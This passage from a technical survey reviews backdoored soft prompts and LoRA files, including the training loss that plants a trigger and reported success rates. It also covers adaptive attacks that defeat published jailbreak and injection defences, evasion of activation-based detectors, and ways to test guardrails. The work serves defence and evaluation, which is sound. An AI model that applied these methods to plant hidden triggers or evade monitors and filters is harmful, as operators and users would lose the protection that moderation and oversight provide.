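Zhang and colleagues, like Yamamoto and Matsuura, worked with chunks of ordinary text, so their results do not measure an attack on a learned prefix. But the equations have some consequences for such an attack.

In a left-to-right model, the user's text can't alter the stored state of a learned prefix, but the prefix alters the state of the text that follows. The proof for exact-prefix reuse compares only tokens. Two requests with the same text but different learned prefixes have different correct states, so the lookup key must also identify the learned prefix. vLLM already includes an identifier for LoRA matrices in the key for the same reason. An operator who adds learned prefixes with custom code could easily forget this step, and one customer's request might then reuse state that the model computed with another customer's prefix or with no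 prefix.

Position-independent reuse makes this mismatch hard to avoid. If the server first processed a web page without the safety prefix, the page's stored state lacks the prefix's influence, even when a later request includes the prefix. The prefix could still affect how the model writes its answer. However, DefensiveToken's vectors preserved answer quality only when they came before the rest of the input, so their influence on how the model processes that input may be important. A simple experiment could test this by running DefensiveToken with and without such reuse.

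### Training against displaced embeddings

All the defences so far keep bad vectors out of the model. A developer can also train the model to behave safely when its embeddings are slightly wrong. This uses the adversarial training that Yang and Liu applied to prefixes, but changes the model's own weights. The aim is for the model to answer harmful requests safely, for example by refusing, even under the worst displacement of length at most ε. Developers usually train on ordinary requests as well so that the model stays useful. Searching for the worst displacement takes little compute because the program can follow the gradient directly instead of testing words, which is also why vector attacks are effective. Finding new adversarial text at every training step would take far longer.

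Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained five open models with two to seven billion parameters in this way. The models became much more resistant to text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and remained useful. Training against vector attacks can therefore also protect against text attacks, at least when the developer trains how the whole model responds to harmful requests.

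Cohen and colleagues' tests of LoRA classifiers on misspelt words showed that this doesn't always happen. In the one-number example, training with ε = 0.3 around the token at 1 covers the range from 0.7 to 1.3, which includes neither of the other tokens nor the point at 1.4 where the classifier fails.

The limit on ε matters more when users can send vectors, because nothing keeps those vectors within it. The server could enforce a maximum distance from the nearest token embedding, and training could then cover the same range, but a range wide enough for useful soft prompts may be too wide to defend. Embedding-level training is therefore better suited to hardening a text-only service than to securing open vector input.

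It also fits poorly with learned prompts, because changing the shared model means retraining every soft prompt made for it. Training only the prefix avoids this, but Yang and Liu's prefixes gained little from it.

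## Poisoned soft prompts and hidden triggers

Most of the attacks so far target components whose developers trained them honestly. An attacker who trains the soft prompt, or supplies some of its training data, can instead plant a backdoor in it. The frozen model may be clean, so inspecting its weights would not reveal the backdoor.

### How training plants a trigger

Ordinary prompt tuning minimises the error on labelled examples. To add a backdoor, the attacker takes some of the examples, inserts a trigger τ, such as a rare word, and changes the label to the answer t that they want. Training then looks for

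minimum over P of: − Σ log Pr( y | [P; E(x)] ) − Σ log Pr( t | [P; E(x + τ)] )

where the first sum runs over ordinary examples and the second over the altered ones. The first term rewards normal answers to ordinary inputs, and the second rewards t whenever the trigger is present.

The soft prompt is the same for every input, but its effect can depend on the text. The frozen model already represents which words a message contains and can give either answer, so the prompt only has to make the answer depend on one particular word. This fits Petrov and colleagues' view that prompts mainly select among existing skills.

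Suppose a forum's moderators download a poisoned soft prompt that labels comments as harmful or harmless. They test it on 10,000 comments and it gets 94% right, as a clean prompt would. If the trigger appears in one comment in a million, the test has about a 1% chance of including it, and a single failure would go unnoticed among 600 ordinary errors. Once the filter is running, it labels any threat that contains the trigger as harmless.

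### A poisoned toxicity filter

*PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) trained prompts of this kind for small versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with the models' weights fixed. Each prompt had 20 vectors, and the trigger was a rare, meaningless token. There were a tenth as many poisoned examples as clean ones in training. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Trigger success is the share of messages from other classes that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class when the trigger was present.

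| Task and model | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | Trigger success, clean prompt | Trigger success, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts, BERT | 83.60 | 84.76 | 3.22 | 99.19 |
| Offensive posts, RoBERTa | 83.95 | 84.42 | 4.67 | 99.35 |
| Offensive posts, T5 | 79.77 | 79.77 | 9.51 | 100.00 |
| Spam (Enron), BERT | 98.70 | 98.68 | 3.53 | 100.00 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI), T5 | 92.53 | 81.36 | 10.10 | 100.00 |

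The poisoned prompts were as accurate as the clean ones on offensive posts and spam. The trigger had little effect on clean prompts, so the weakness came from the poisoning. But poisoning lowered T5's accuracy on QNLI by 11 points, which a careful buyer might notice.

The attack reached 99% success with a prompt of just one vector. On film reviews, it worked well when only 0.5% of the data was poisoned, or about 300 examples in 60,000. At 0.1%, success fell to between 11% and 17%. Longer prompts were sometimes much easier to poison. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, trigger success on RoBERTa was 11% with 20 vectors and 82% with 50.

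One prompt could also hold five backdoors, each with a different target class. T5's ordinary accuracy fell from 55% to 42%, although Du and colleagues say the backdoors did not damage it.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's data. Du and colleagues trained prompts on one collection of abusive posts and used them on another. The trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was at most four points lower than with a clean prompt trained on the second collection. The backdoor also worked on offensive posts when the prompts were trained on film reviews, but those prompts classified only 34% to 43% of ordinary posts correctly, so even a brief test would have exposed them.

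### Optimised triggers and very small training sets

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers trained on only 16 examples per class, even fewer than the agile classifiers had. Older backdoor attacks did badly in this setting. The two with the highest success rates reduced accuracy on two-class tasks to about 50%, no better than guessing.

BadPrompt takes its triggers from examples of the target class, choosing words that already push a clean classifier towards that class. It drops candidates that resemble examples of other classes and learns which of the remaining triggers suits each message. The experiments used RoBERTa-large with two methods of training continuous prompts, P-tuning and DART, and five datasets of reviews and other short texts. The triggers flipped 89.4% to 99.2% of correct answers, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed between 85.0% and 92.2%. On three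 of the datasets, two poisoned examples out of 32 were enough for a success rate above 97%.

These figures are weaker evidence about soft prompts than those of Du and colleagues. BadPrompt's training also adjusts the language model's weights, so part of the backdoor may be in those weights. The triggers are also words that already favour the target class, so some of them might make a clean classifier predict that class too.

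*POISONPROMPT* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) kept the model frozen and poisoned 5% of the training data. It alternated between training the prompt and using gradients to improve the trigger. With LLaMA-7B on MNLI, the trigger worked 100% of the time for prompt tuning and for P-tuning v2, a form of prefix tuning, and 93.2% of the time for a prompt made of real tokens. Accuracy losses were under 10% in every case and smaller for soft prompts than for text prompts. A buyer with no clean version for comparison could miss even a loss of several points.

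The gap between 100% and 93.2% doesn't show that soft prompts are easier to poison. The text prompt had only four tokens, while the soft prompts had 10 to 32 vectors. The text prompt was also a poor classifier, with 46.5% accuracy on a task where guessing gets 33%. On SST-2, the trigger also worked 100% of the time with LLaMA's text prompt.

The backdoor in POISONPROMPT also makes the model produce words other than the usual label words, which is not what a person evading a filter would want. A filter that compares only the scores of "yes" and "no" might still block the message, and the low total probability of those two words could reveal the trigger. An attacker can avoid both problems by making "no" the target, as in the forum example.

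### Newer evidence from larger models

These early experiments covered only classification, mostly on models with under a billion parameters. In *BadSKP*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models of seven and eight billion parameters that answer questions using a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and organisations. For each question, a small trained network converts the relevant facts into a soft prompt, which the model receives along with the same facts as text.

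In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker supplies the trained network and inserts false entries into the graph. The trigger is a question about a particular university, politician, country or city. After the victim fine-tuned the network on clean data, Llama 2 7B still responded to 87% to 100% of questions about that name as the attacker intended, with either a refusal or an irrelevant answer. Accuracy on other questions fell by at most five points. A weaker attacker, who could only edit the graph, caused refusals 80% to 100% of the time on four models, including Qwen3-8B.

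Fine-tuning a suspect component on clean data, a common defence, did not remove the backdoor, which the attackers had trained to survive fine-tuning. Another common defence, removing database entries with improbable wording, left the stronger attack with success rates of 71% to 100%. A well-known name is not improbable, and the attackers chose fluent text for the false entries.

Lyu and colleagues propose a monitor that flags an input when the internal state that produces the model's answer no longer resembles the states for the words of the question. They report that it works well, but they don't describe an attacker who trains the network to keep the resemblance high.

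The soft prompt in these systems changes with each question, so the results provide little evidence about how easily someone could poison a fixed moderation prompt on a model of this size. Du and colleagues needed only one vector on small models, so a larger model's size seems unlikely to prevent the attack, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Why reading the vectors does not help

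The obvious way to inspect a soft prompt is to look up the token nearest to each vector. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be almost anything. They trained soft prompts on GPT-2 large while pulling the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. The program minimised

error on the task + γ × distance from the chosen text,

with γ = 0.01. They did this for five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. On four of the tasks, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text at least 94% on average, and accuracy was no more than about 2% below that of unconstrained prompts. One soft prompt that sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

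Part of the reason is that many vectors share the same nearest token. In the earlier example with tokens at −0.5, 1 and 2.2 on a line, the token at 1 is the nearest to every point between 0.25 and 1.6, yet the classifier's harm score varies from 0 to 1.32 over that range. A deep network can turn small input differences into large output differences, so the space around a few ordinary words contains prompts for many different tasks.

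The effect was stronger in larger models. Accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and by 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). The effect was much weaker for very short prompts, because four vectors could not match a chosen text and also do the task well. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task worked no better than pulling them towards irrelevant text. DRO's safety prompts are consistent with these results, since they read almost exactly like the original instruction but work much better.

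Khashabi and colleagues warn that a vendor could show customers a harmless reading of a prompt that, for example, ranks job applicants unfairly. They did not build such a prompt or plant any triggers. But their method only adds a term to the training loss, and planting a backdoor does the same, so an attacker could probably combine the two.

### Written prompts, LoRA files and whole models

A written prompt can carry a backdoor too. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes attackers who add a hidden instruction and matching examples to a normal system prompt. An auditor who reads that prompt has a good chance of spotting the instruction, but in the paper's scenario, neither the company deploying the model nor its users can see the prompt. Text optimised by a program, like PAT's safety prefixes, is often gibberish, so it is not much easier to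 audit than vectors.

People can't read LoRA files either, but researchers have built detectors for them. A LoRA update is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each independent direction. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response might concentrate the update in a few directions. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier on 20 statistics from each file, most of them based on singular values. For each of three models with two to three billion parameters, the classifier correctly sorted all 50 clean and 50 poisoned files in the test set.

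This success did not carry over to a different collection of files. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on poisoned files for Llama 2 7B, each time leaving one kind of backdoor out of the training data. One was their own, Z-PEFT, which computes statistics for every attention head and layer, and another was *PEFTGuard* (2024), which analyses the raw weights. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

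| Backdoor left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The method by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three kinds of backdoor it had trained on, so unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain its low scores. The test files covered two of the four attention matrices the method normally uses, and the attacks differed from those in its original test. Either difference could have contributed.

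Z-PEFT did best, but its AUC fell to 0.635 on one unfamiliar backdoor in a more varied collection. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a poisoned file to have normal-looking statistics, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed the attacker would not try this.

Soft prompts seem to have no comparable detector. The LoRA detectors don't accept them as input, and training a new one would require many clean and poisoned examples. Pitzalis and colleagues used a collection of 13,300 LoRA files, and no similar collection appears to exist for soft prompts.

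An attacker can also poison the whole model. *LMSanitator* (2023) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored model and advertises it as good for spam detection. A company tunes its own clean soft prompt on this model, and the attacker then gets spam past the filter by including a trigger. In their work on triggers in pretrained models, Xu and colleagues also planted backdoors during pretraining by tying each trigger to a fixed internal vector. The backdoors survived later training with written prompts and label words, which they attribute to how little that training changes the model. Prompt tuning doesn't change the model's weights at all, so one would expect a backdoor in the base model to survive it just as easily.

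### Who trains, stores and distributes the file

Several parties may handle a soft prompt before it reaches a filter: one labels the examples, another may train the prompt, a public repository may store the file, and an operator loads it. Du and colleagues point out that the OpenPrompt toolkit lets users load prompts trained by third parties, and they imagine an attacker uploading a poisoned prompt to GitHub. Yao and colleagues describe prompts as goods that engineers sell on marketplaces or license to model providers.

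Outsourcing the training creates a different risk. In BadPrompt's scenario, a customer uploads a small, clean dataset to an AI service, and the service returns a poisoned classifier. The customer may have verified both the data and the base model, but doesn't control the training.

If a vendor distributed safety patches as soft prompts, one poisoned file could reach every customer. The danger to moderation is mostly hypothetical so far, because soft-prompt filters seem to be rare. LoRA files are a more immediate concern, because people already share them widely on the model repository Hugging Face.

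### Signatures and training records

A signed checksum can reveal tampering on the server and also protects against a compromised repository. But a malicious vendor can sign a poisoned prompt, and an honest vendor can sign one without knowing that the training data was poisoned. The prompt's signature also doesn't cover the base model, which needs its own.

Records of the training data help most when the dataset is small. A person can read all 80 examples behind an agile classifier, but not a dataset of 60,000, and might notice a rare token next to a wrong label. BadPrompt's triggers are harder to spot because they are words that occur naturally in the target class, and two poisoned examples can be enough to plant the backdoor.

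A record also doesn't prove that the trainer used only the listed data. A customer with the data, the code and the starting values could repeat the training and compare the results. But small numerical differences between machines may prevent an exact match, and similar accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show whether the prompt has a hidden trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

An operator can look for a trigger by inserting words into harmful messages and checking whether the filter then clears the messages. Trying each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens in 100 messages takes 3.2 million classifications, which many companies can afford. A three-token trigger has about 33 trillion possible combinations, so the search needs gradients or some other guide and may miss the trigger.

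*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoors it tested, so a search may succeed without finding the exact trigger. But a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model, and a search for single words would miss both.

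False alarms are another problem, because Yang and Liu's universal triggers also worked on unpoisoned prefixes. Finding a working trigger is therefore a good reason to reject a filter, but it is poor evidence that anyone poisoned it.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to find backdoor triggers without blind search. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it prompts a suspect model to reproduce poisoned training examples from memory, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these candidates by their effect on the model. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor and found that only one of 512 samples from the model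 was related to that backdoor.

The scanner seems poorly suited to soft prompts. A file of 20,480 numbers can store little text, and training a classifier to answer "yes" or "no" does not encourage memorisation. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested the scanner on soft prompts.

### Monitoring for the hidden behaviour

A monitor that reads the model's internal state might detect that a backdoor is active even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on internal states achieved an AUC above 0.99 on models with planted backdoors. It cautions that they may fail on other model families or on backdoors trained to evade them.

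Finding where a model detects a trigger may not be enough to stop the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

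### Removing a backdoor by retraining

Removing a backdoor from a full model usually means editing or retraining its weights without damaging anything else. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes a weight-editing method that assumes the defender already knows the trigger. For LoRA files, *PEFTGuard* had the most success with Fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean pretrained ones, but a soft prompt has no clean pretrained version to blend with.

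However, if the poison is only in the soft prompt or an unmerged LoRA file, the operator can delete that component. Training a small replacement prompt takes little compute. The replacement should be trained from fresh starting values, because the networks in BadSKP kept their backdoors when the victim continued training them on clean data.

A replacement soft prompt trained on the same poisoned examples will probably have the same backdoor, so the operator also needs data from a source they trust. A customer who bought the original prompt may not have enough labelled examples to train a replacement that matches its accuracy. If the backdoor is in the base model, every soft prompt trained on that model may inherit it.

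## How adaptive attackers defeat guardrails, and how to test for it

A guardrail test, like a search for a hidden trigger, can miss failures. The easiest test is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. Many published robustness figures come from such lists and tend to be too optimistic.

An attack success rate measured on a fixed list describes how a filter performs when attacks arrive in the same proportions as on the list. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 listed attacks, for an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who discovers one of the other ten can keep using it, and can rework the 990 blocked attacks until some get through. Developers often train filters on the same public attacks or close relatives of them, which improves the measured rate but provides little evidence about how the filter handles new attacks.

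### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted the kind of attack that seemed most promising against each defence, choosing from gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

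| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted part of the input | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted data | over 95% |
| RPO | adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | retrains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | retrains the model against injections | every case tested |
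| MetaSecAlign | retrains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | separate detectors | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input distracts a second model from a secret task | bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had made these defenses look much stronger. On AgentDojo, a set of injection tests for AI agents, the attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

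None of the 12 defences is a soft prompt. RPO comes closest because it uses gradients to find its text, much as PAT does to find its safety prefixes. StruQ is also informative because it uses the same training data and loss as DefensiveToken. In the DefensiveToken tests, GCG beat StruQ less than 40% of the time on average. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues beat it every time, though on different models and tasks. The gap suggests that testing with GCG can badly underestimate a defence's weakness, so GCG's success rate of roughly 49% against DefensiveToken probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

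These results show that someone with ample computing power can break the defences, but not what resources an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on resources, and their search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score. A real service can hide that score and limit attempts. Even so, people with limited feedback beat every defence they tried. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. The resulting 100% is the participants' collective success rate, not that of a typical attacker.

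Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they stop unsophisticated attackers cheaply.

### Detectors that read the model's internal state

A detector can also look for signs of a jailbreak in the main model's activations or gradients, where the attacker's wording might matter less. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four such detectors with a version of GCG designed to get a harmful answer while avoiding detection. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The first column of figures shows detection of ordinary GCG attacks, which are not designed to avoid detection.

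| Detector | Detected, ordinary GCG | Detected, adaptive, Llama 2 7B | Detected, adaptive, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |

A low detection rate does no harm if the evasive text no longer works on the main model. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a joint rate, which they calculate as

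joint success = attack success × (1 − detection rate).

Against HiddenDetect on Llama 2, this product is 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78. The average over the four detectors was 0.60 on Llama 2 and 0.88 on Vicuna, so the attacker gave up little by avoiding detection. The product equals the true joint rate only if detection is unrelated to whether the attack works. Counting the attempts that both work and evade detection would avoid that assumption.

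Their own detector tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours among reference prompts change from layer to layer. It still caught 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. But its score is based on rankings, which have no useful gradient, so the attack had to optimise a substitute. Such scores are a common source of gradient obfuscation, and an attack that needs no gradients might do better. The results are encouraging, but they come from the detector's own developers, and outsiders should now try to lower the detection rates.

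Some detectors also wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, HSF flagged 32% of these, and SelfDefend, which asks a language model to judge the prompt, flagged 55%. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

### When instructions and content share one stream of text

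Many recent guards are language models that read a written policy and question, followed by the message to judge. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied a weakness of this design. The guard receives its instructions and the untrusted message as one stream of text, so if part of the message resembles the instructions, the guard may judge something other than the harmful request. An ordinary classifier with an output head can also misjudge a message, but it doesn't have this weakness because its weights, not its input, determine its task.

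A soft-prompt classifier gets its task from vectors that an attacker can't reproduce in text. However, the frozen model can still follow written instructions, so instructions in a message might interfere with the learned task. Nobody seems to have measured how often they would override it.

Kanwat worked mainly with Shieldstral, a guard with three billion parameters. It flagged only about 47% of harmful test messages before any attack, and the attack figures count only messages that it flagged. Attacks of this kind then got 75% of those messages past it. To fix this, Kanwat trained LoRA matrices so that the guard's score for a whole message c would match

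target(c) = the larger of f₀(c) and the highest f₀(s) among its parts s,

where f₀ is the original guard's score. If the whole message scores 0.02 but its two parts score 0.98 and 0.01 on their own, the target is 0.98. The training program created the attacks itself, so it knew where each part began.

A simpler training target, the original message's score without the added text, taught the guard to ignore the added text even when that text was the harmful part. The guard flagged only 0.8% of such messages, compared with all of them when the target was the maximum.

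The success rate of attack types that Kanwat had kept out of training fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary messages. This nearly solved the problem by the usual standard, which is a test on held-out attacks. Kanwat then tested the trained guard on 50 harmful requests with attackers who could see the guard's score.

| Test | Trained guard | Trained guard with boundary tokens |
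|---|---|---|
| A list of 684 attacks, all tried on each request | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| A search guided by the score, up to 300 tries per request | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| GCG | 20 of 20 | not run |

The search succeeded on nearly 12 times as many requests as the list, with fewer than half as many tries per request. Most of its successes used arrangements that the training had barely covered. The list was more varied than most benchmarks, so fixed lists seem to have a weakness beyond being too short.

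The boundary tokens are two vectors that mark the beginning and end of the message. No text can produce them, and they are trained together with the LoRA matrices, so they resemble a very small soft prompt. Untrained boundary tokens did nothing to stop the attacks. Training them along with the guard changed results on held-out attacks by less than a percentage point, but blocked 13 more requests under the guided search. This suggests that learned vectors can help a guard distinguish its own instructions from an attacker's text, though the evidence is modest because it comes from 50 requests and one training run per version.

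On 26 of the 47 requests where the guided search succeeded, it also succeeded when it added only harmless text that did not imitate the guard's instructions. About half of the remaining weakness is therefore ordinary misclassification, which could affect any text classifier. Fixing the specific weakness to imitated instructions also increased false alarms on another guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, which went from flagging 2.4% of harmless messages containing text that resembled its instructions to flagging 22.5%.

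### Guardrails that have mostly held

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have resisted attack much better. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated examples of each, which other programs translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreak techniques. The team fine-tuned one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the main model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

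They invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

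The red-teaming result comes from that prototype, which also refused many harmless requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to computing costs. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the main model alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with more testing, attackers eventually found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a system of the same design, including four universal jailbreaks. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if it produces sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. The separate classifiers had trouble with requests and answers whose meaning was clear only when read together, so the new systems use a classifier that reads both. The final version first checks all traffic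 with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations and adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused | Computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
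| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. This is strong evidence that a guardrail can make attacks laborious without bothering many users. There is weaker evidence that the system is more robust than its predecessors. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have led to about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

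Several differences may explain why these results look so much better than those of Nasr and colleagues. A universal jailbreak is harder to achieve than one successful attack. The forbidden field is also narrow, the training sets are large, and the models are private, so attackers can't compute gradients. A soft prompt trained on 80 examples and placed on a public model might have a narrow field, but it would lack the large training set and the private model.

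### What a second filter adds

An operator can add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each filter misses 5% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, a twentieth of what either misses alone. If an adaptive attacker beats each filter 70% of the time, adding the second filter lowers the attacker's success rate from 70% to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, under the same assumption of independence.

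Errors are often not independent. For two filters that check the same message, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies this formula to the two examples.

| Correlation of errors | Each filter misses 5% | Each filter misses 70% |
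|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 1 | 5% | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the pair of good filters misses almost seven times as many messages as it would if the filters were independent. Correlation matters less in the second column because those filters are already so weak.

The 70% may also come from separate attacks, each designed for one filter. A message that beats the first filter might fail against the second, so the pair's true rate could be below 49%. An attacker who searches for text that beats both at once could succeed more often. Measuring the true rate requires an attack on the complete pipeline. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a filter pipeline that cut the success of ordinary attacks to 0% on one dataset, but an attack designed for pipelines succeeded 71% of the time.

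Alotaibi and Ahmed found that testing safeguards separately underestimated both how often attacks succeeded against the combined stack and how often harmless requests went unanswered. For a stack of six safeguards around Vicuna 7B, they predicted a 47% attack success rate by counting the harmful requests on which all six had failed individually. A direct attack on the stack succeeded 57% of the time. For a stack of seven, the separate tests predicted that 60% of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones would go unanswered, but 83% did. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

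### Why filters on one frozen model may fail together

Two soft-prompt filters built on the same frozen model share all of its layers, so a text that those layers represent poorly may get past both. The earlier experiments on transfer between tuned image models support this concern.

Studies of ordinary mistakes also support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, reached a similar conclusion about models that share training data, algorithms or a foundation model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared language models that judge answers. Two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared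 with an average of 0.24 between different models. If two filters each miss 5%, together they would let through 1.4% at a correlation of 0.24 and 2.1% at 0.38.

Those judges were not under attack, however, and failures can also correlate because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the same chatbot twice with no safeguard, the results correlated at 0.62, about as strongly as those for any pair of safeguards. Differences between requests accounted for most of the correlation between safeguards, so their experiment can't show that a shared model made the safeguards fail together. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing two soft prompts on one frozen model with two soft prompts on different models.

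Adding a different kind of filter may help more than training a second copy of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between a probe on the main model's activations and a separate text classifier than between two text classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better. Pairing a soft-prompt filter with another type of filter on a different base model seems a sensible default until someone measures the alternatives.

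### A test for a soft-prompt component

The tester should first write down the attacker's access and goal, then set the filter's threshold using harmless messages and keep it fixed. Changing the threshold after seeing the attacks would tune the filter to that test.

Any gradient-based attack must compute gradients through the frozen model and the soft prompt together, to avoid the mistake that made the CIFAR-10 classifiers look robust. The tester should also use at least one gradient-free method, in case of gradient obfuscation, and should have people try to break the guardrail.

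The attack has to target the whole pipeline. If a chatbot has input and output filters, an attack succeeds only when the same message passes the input filter and gets a harmful answer that passes the output filter. The search should account for all three steps, and the tester should count complete successes instead of multiplying the stages' separate success rates. Someone should read a sample of the supposed successes, because automatic graders make mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of identical repeated calls.

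A result is hard to interpret without the attack budget, so a test report should state the number of queries per request, the computing time, the number of restarts and the hours of human effort. With its usual settings, GCG tries 512 texts in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, whereas Kanwat's search used at most 300. Plotting success against budget is also useful, because if the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure reflects the budget more than the strength of the defence.

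The number of requests matters too. If attacks fail on all 50 requests in a test, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level.

A tester can find out how much protection comes from keeping the prompt secret by building attacks with different levels of access and running them all on the real component.

| What the attacker has when building the attack | What the result measures |
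|---|---|
| the frozen model only | risk from an outsider who ignores the prompt |
| the frozen model and a substitute prompt trained on similar data | risk from an outsider who prepares for the prompt |
| the frozen model and the real prompt | risk after the prompt leaks |
| the frozen model and the previous version of the prompt | whether replacing the prompt stops existing attacks |
| queries to the running service | risk from an ordinary user |

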